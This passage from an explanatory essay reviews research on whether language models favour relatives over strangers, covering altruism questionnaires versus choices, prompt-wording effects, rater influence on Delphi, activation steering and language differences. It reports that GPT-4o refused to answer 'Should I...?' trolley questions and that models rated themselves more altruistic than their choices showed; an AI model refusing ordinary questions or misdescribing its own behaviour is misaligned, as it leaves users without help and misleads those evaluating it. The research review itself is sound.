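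Models can predict partiality without recommending it. But this doesn't establish a gap between the models and the public, because it compares a model's own answers to different questions. Many people might also say that reporting a brother's burglary is right but admit that they wouldn't do it. Reporting a crime also involves fairness and law, and someone who would report her brother might still pay his rent before helping a stranger.

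The money task would be a better test, since nationally representative samples in 60 countries have already done it. The closest equivalent for models is in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), where a model plays a supporter of one political party and decides how much money to share with a supporter of the same party or a rival one. This tests whether a model can imitate a partisan, but not how it would advise someone to divide 1,000 dollars between a cousin and a stranger.

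We couldn't conclude much from a model always recommending an equal split. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports a pilot in which models could choose a selfish, generous or balanced option, and every model chose the balanced one every time. A model that always picks the middle option would count as a perfect universalist in the money task, whoever the recipients were. Researchers would have to make the recipients' needs unequal so that the impartial answer differed from the balanced one.

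### From a rating to advice

For the main study, Andric removed the balanced option and gave 24 models 17 situations with two choices each. In one, a friend has 100 dollars and must keep it all or donate it all. On a questionnaire about their own altruism, the models placed themselves on average 77.5 percent of the way up the scale, but they picked the generous option in only 65.6 percent of the choices. Andric calls the difference overconfidence, but a position on a rating scale and a share of choices are different quantities, so they could differ even in a perfectly consistent model.

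Models that rated themselves as more altruistic chose the generous option somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.36), but the plausible range runs from −0.04 to 0.66. The 24 models tested are too few to show whether the questionnaire predicts choices moderately well or not at all. The models were also advising a friend and had nothing to lose themselves. The choices were mostly between helping oneself and helping someone else, so a model could be generous in all of them and still put a friend's family before strangers.

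People who want advice describe a particular case rather than the general statements used in questionnaires. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the two by asking models to endorse a principle, such as sacrificing one life to save five, and then to choose in a concrete situation, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve. The details of a case can lead a model to apply a different principle. A model might agree that we should care about everyone equally, yet treat the brother's unpaid rent as the problem the woman with 1,000 dollars wants to solve when she describes it.

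A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich 2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. GPT-4o's low rate came from refusals to answer when the user asked "Should I...?", apparently because of its safety training. When asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models usually gave the utilitarian answer. This evidence is about instrumental harm, but tests of impartial beneficence have the same problem. If a model refused to tell the woman what to do with her savings, that would not show that it favored giving them to her brother, and if it said she may give them to the stranger, that would not show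 that it thought she was obliged to.

### Text, raters and instructions

A model that scores differently from the public may reflect the people who supplied its training data rather than its developer. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) studied Delphi, which the research institute AllenAI trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, most of them from paid online workers. Delphi could only approve, disapprove or stay neutral, so Fraser and colleagues turned each Oxford item into a pair of scenarios. Delphi agreed with all the impartial beneficence items and none of the instrumental harm items. Fraser and colleagues conclude that its moral principles generally mirror those of the groups that supplied the judgements.

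Raters' opinions can't fully explain the perfect score, though. Workers on Mechanical Turk, which supplied some of Delphi's raters, scored only slightly above neutral on impartial beneficence in the experiments by Capraro and his co-authors. A model trained to give the most common answer may turn a slight leaning among its raters into complete agreement. It would then be more impartial than nearly all the people it learned from, without anyone intending it.

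Developers' values can't be the whole explanation either. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus come from the same company and model family, yet their scores differed by 1.3 points. Size may have made the difference, but models of different sizes can also differ in their training text, their feedback and how well they follow an argument. Marraffini and colleagues tested only models that had gone through the later stages of training. To separate the causes, researchers would need to score the same model before and after each stage. It would also help to know what the people who write the instructions think they owe to strangers.

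Developers can also change a model's partiality after training. Sauter and Schirmer compared a small Llama model's internal activity when it read the original dilemmas with its activity when it read the versions about relatives. Weakening this difference removed the model's extra willingness to break rules for family, and strengthening it increased that willingness, while scores on tests of general ability fell by one to three percentage points. Standing instructions, which developers can place before every conversation, also shifted the answers, though less predictably. Andric's models all ran with their providers' default instructions, so his results reflect the combined effect of each model and its instructions.

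The gap between models and the public may depend on the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements vary with the language of the prompt and only partly match the values of the people who speak it. The Greatest Good Benchmark used only English, so it would not detect a model that scores above the public in one language and level with it in another.
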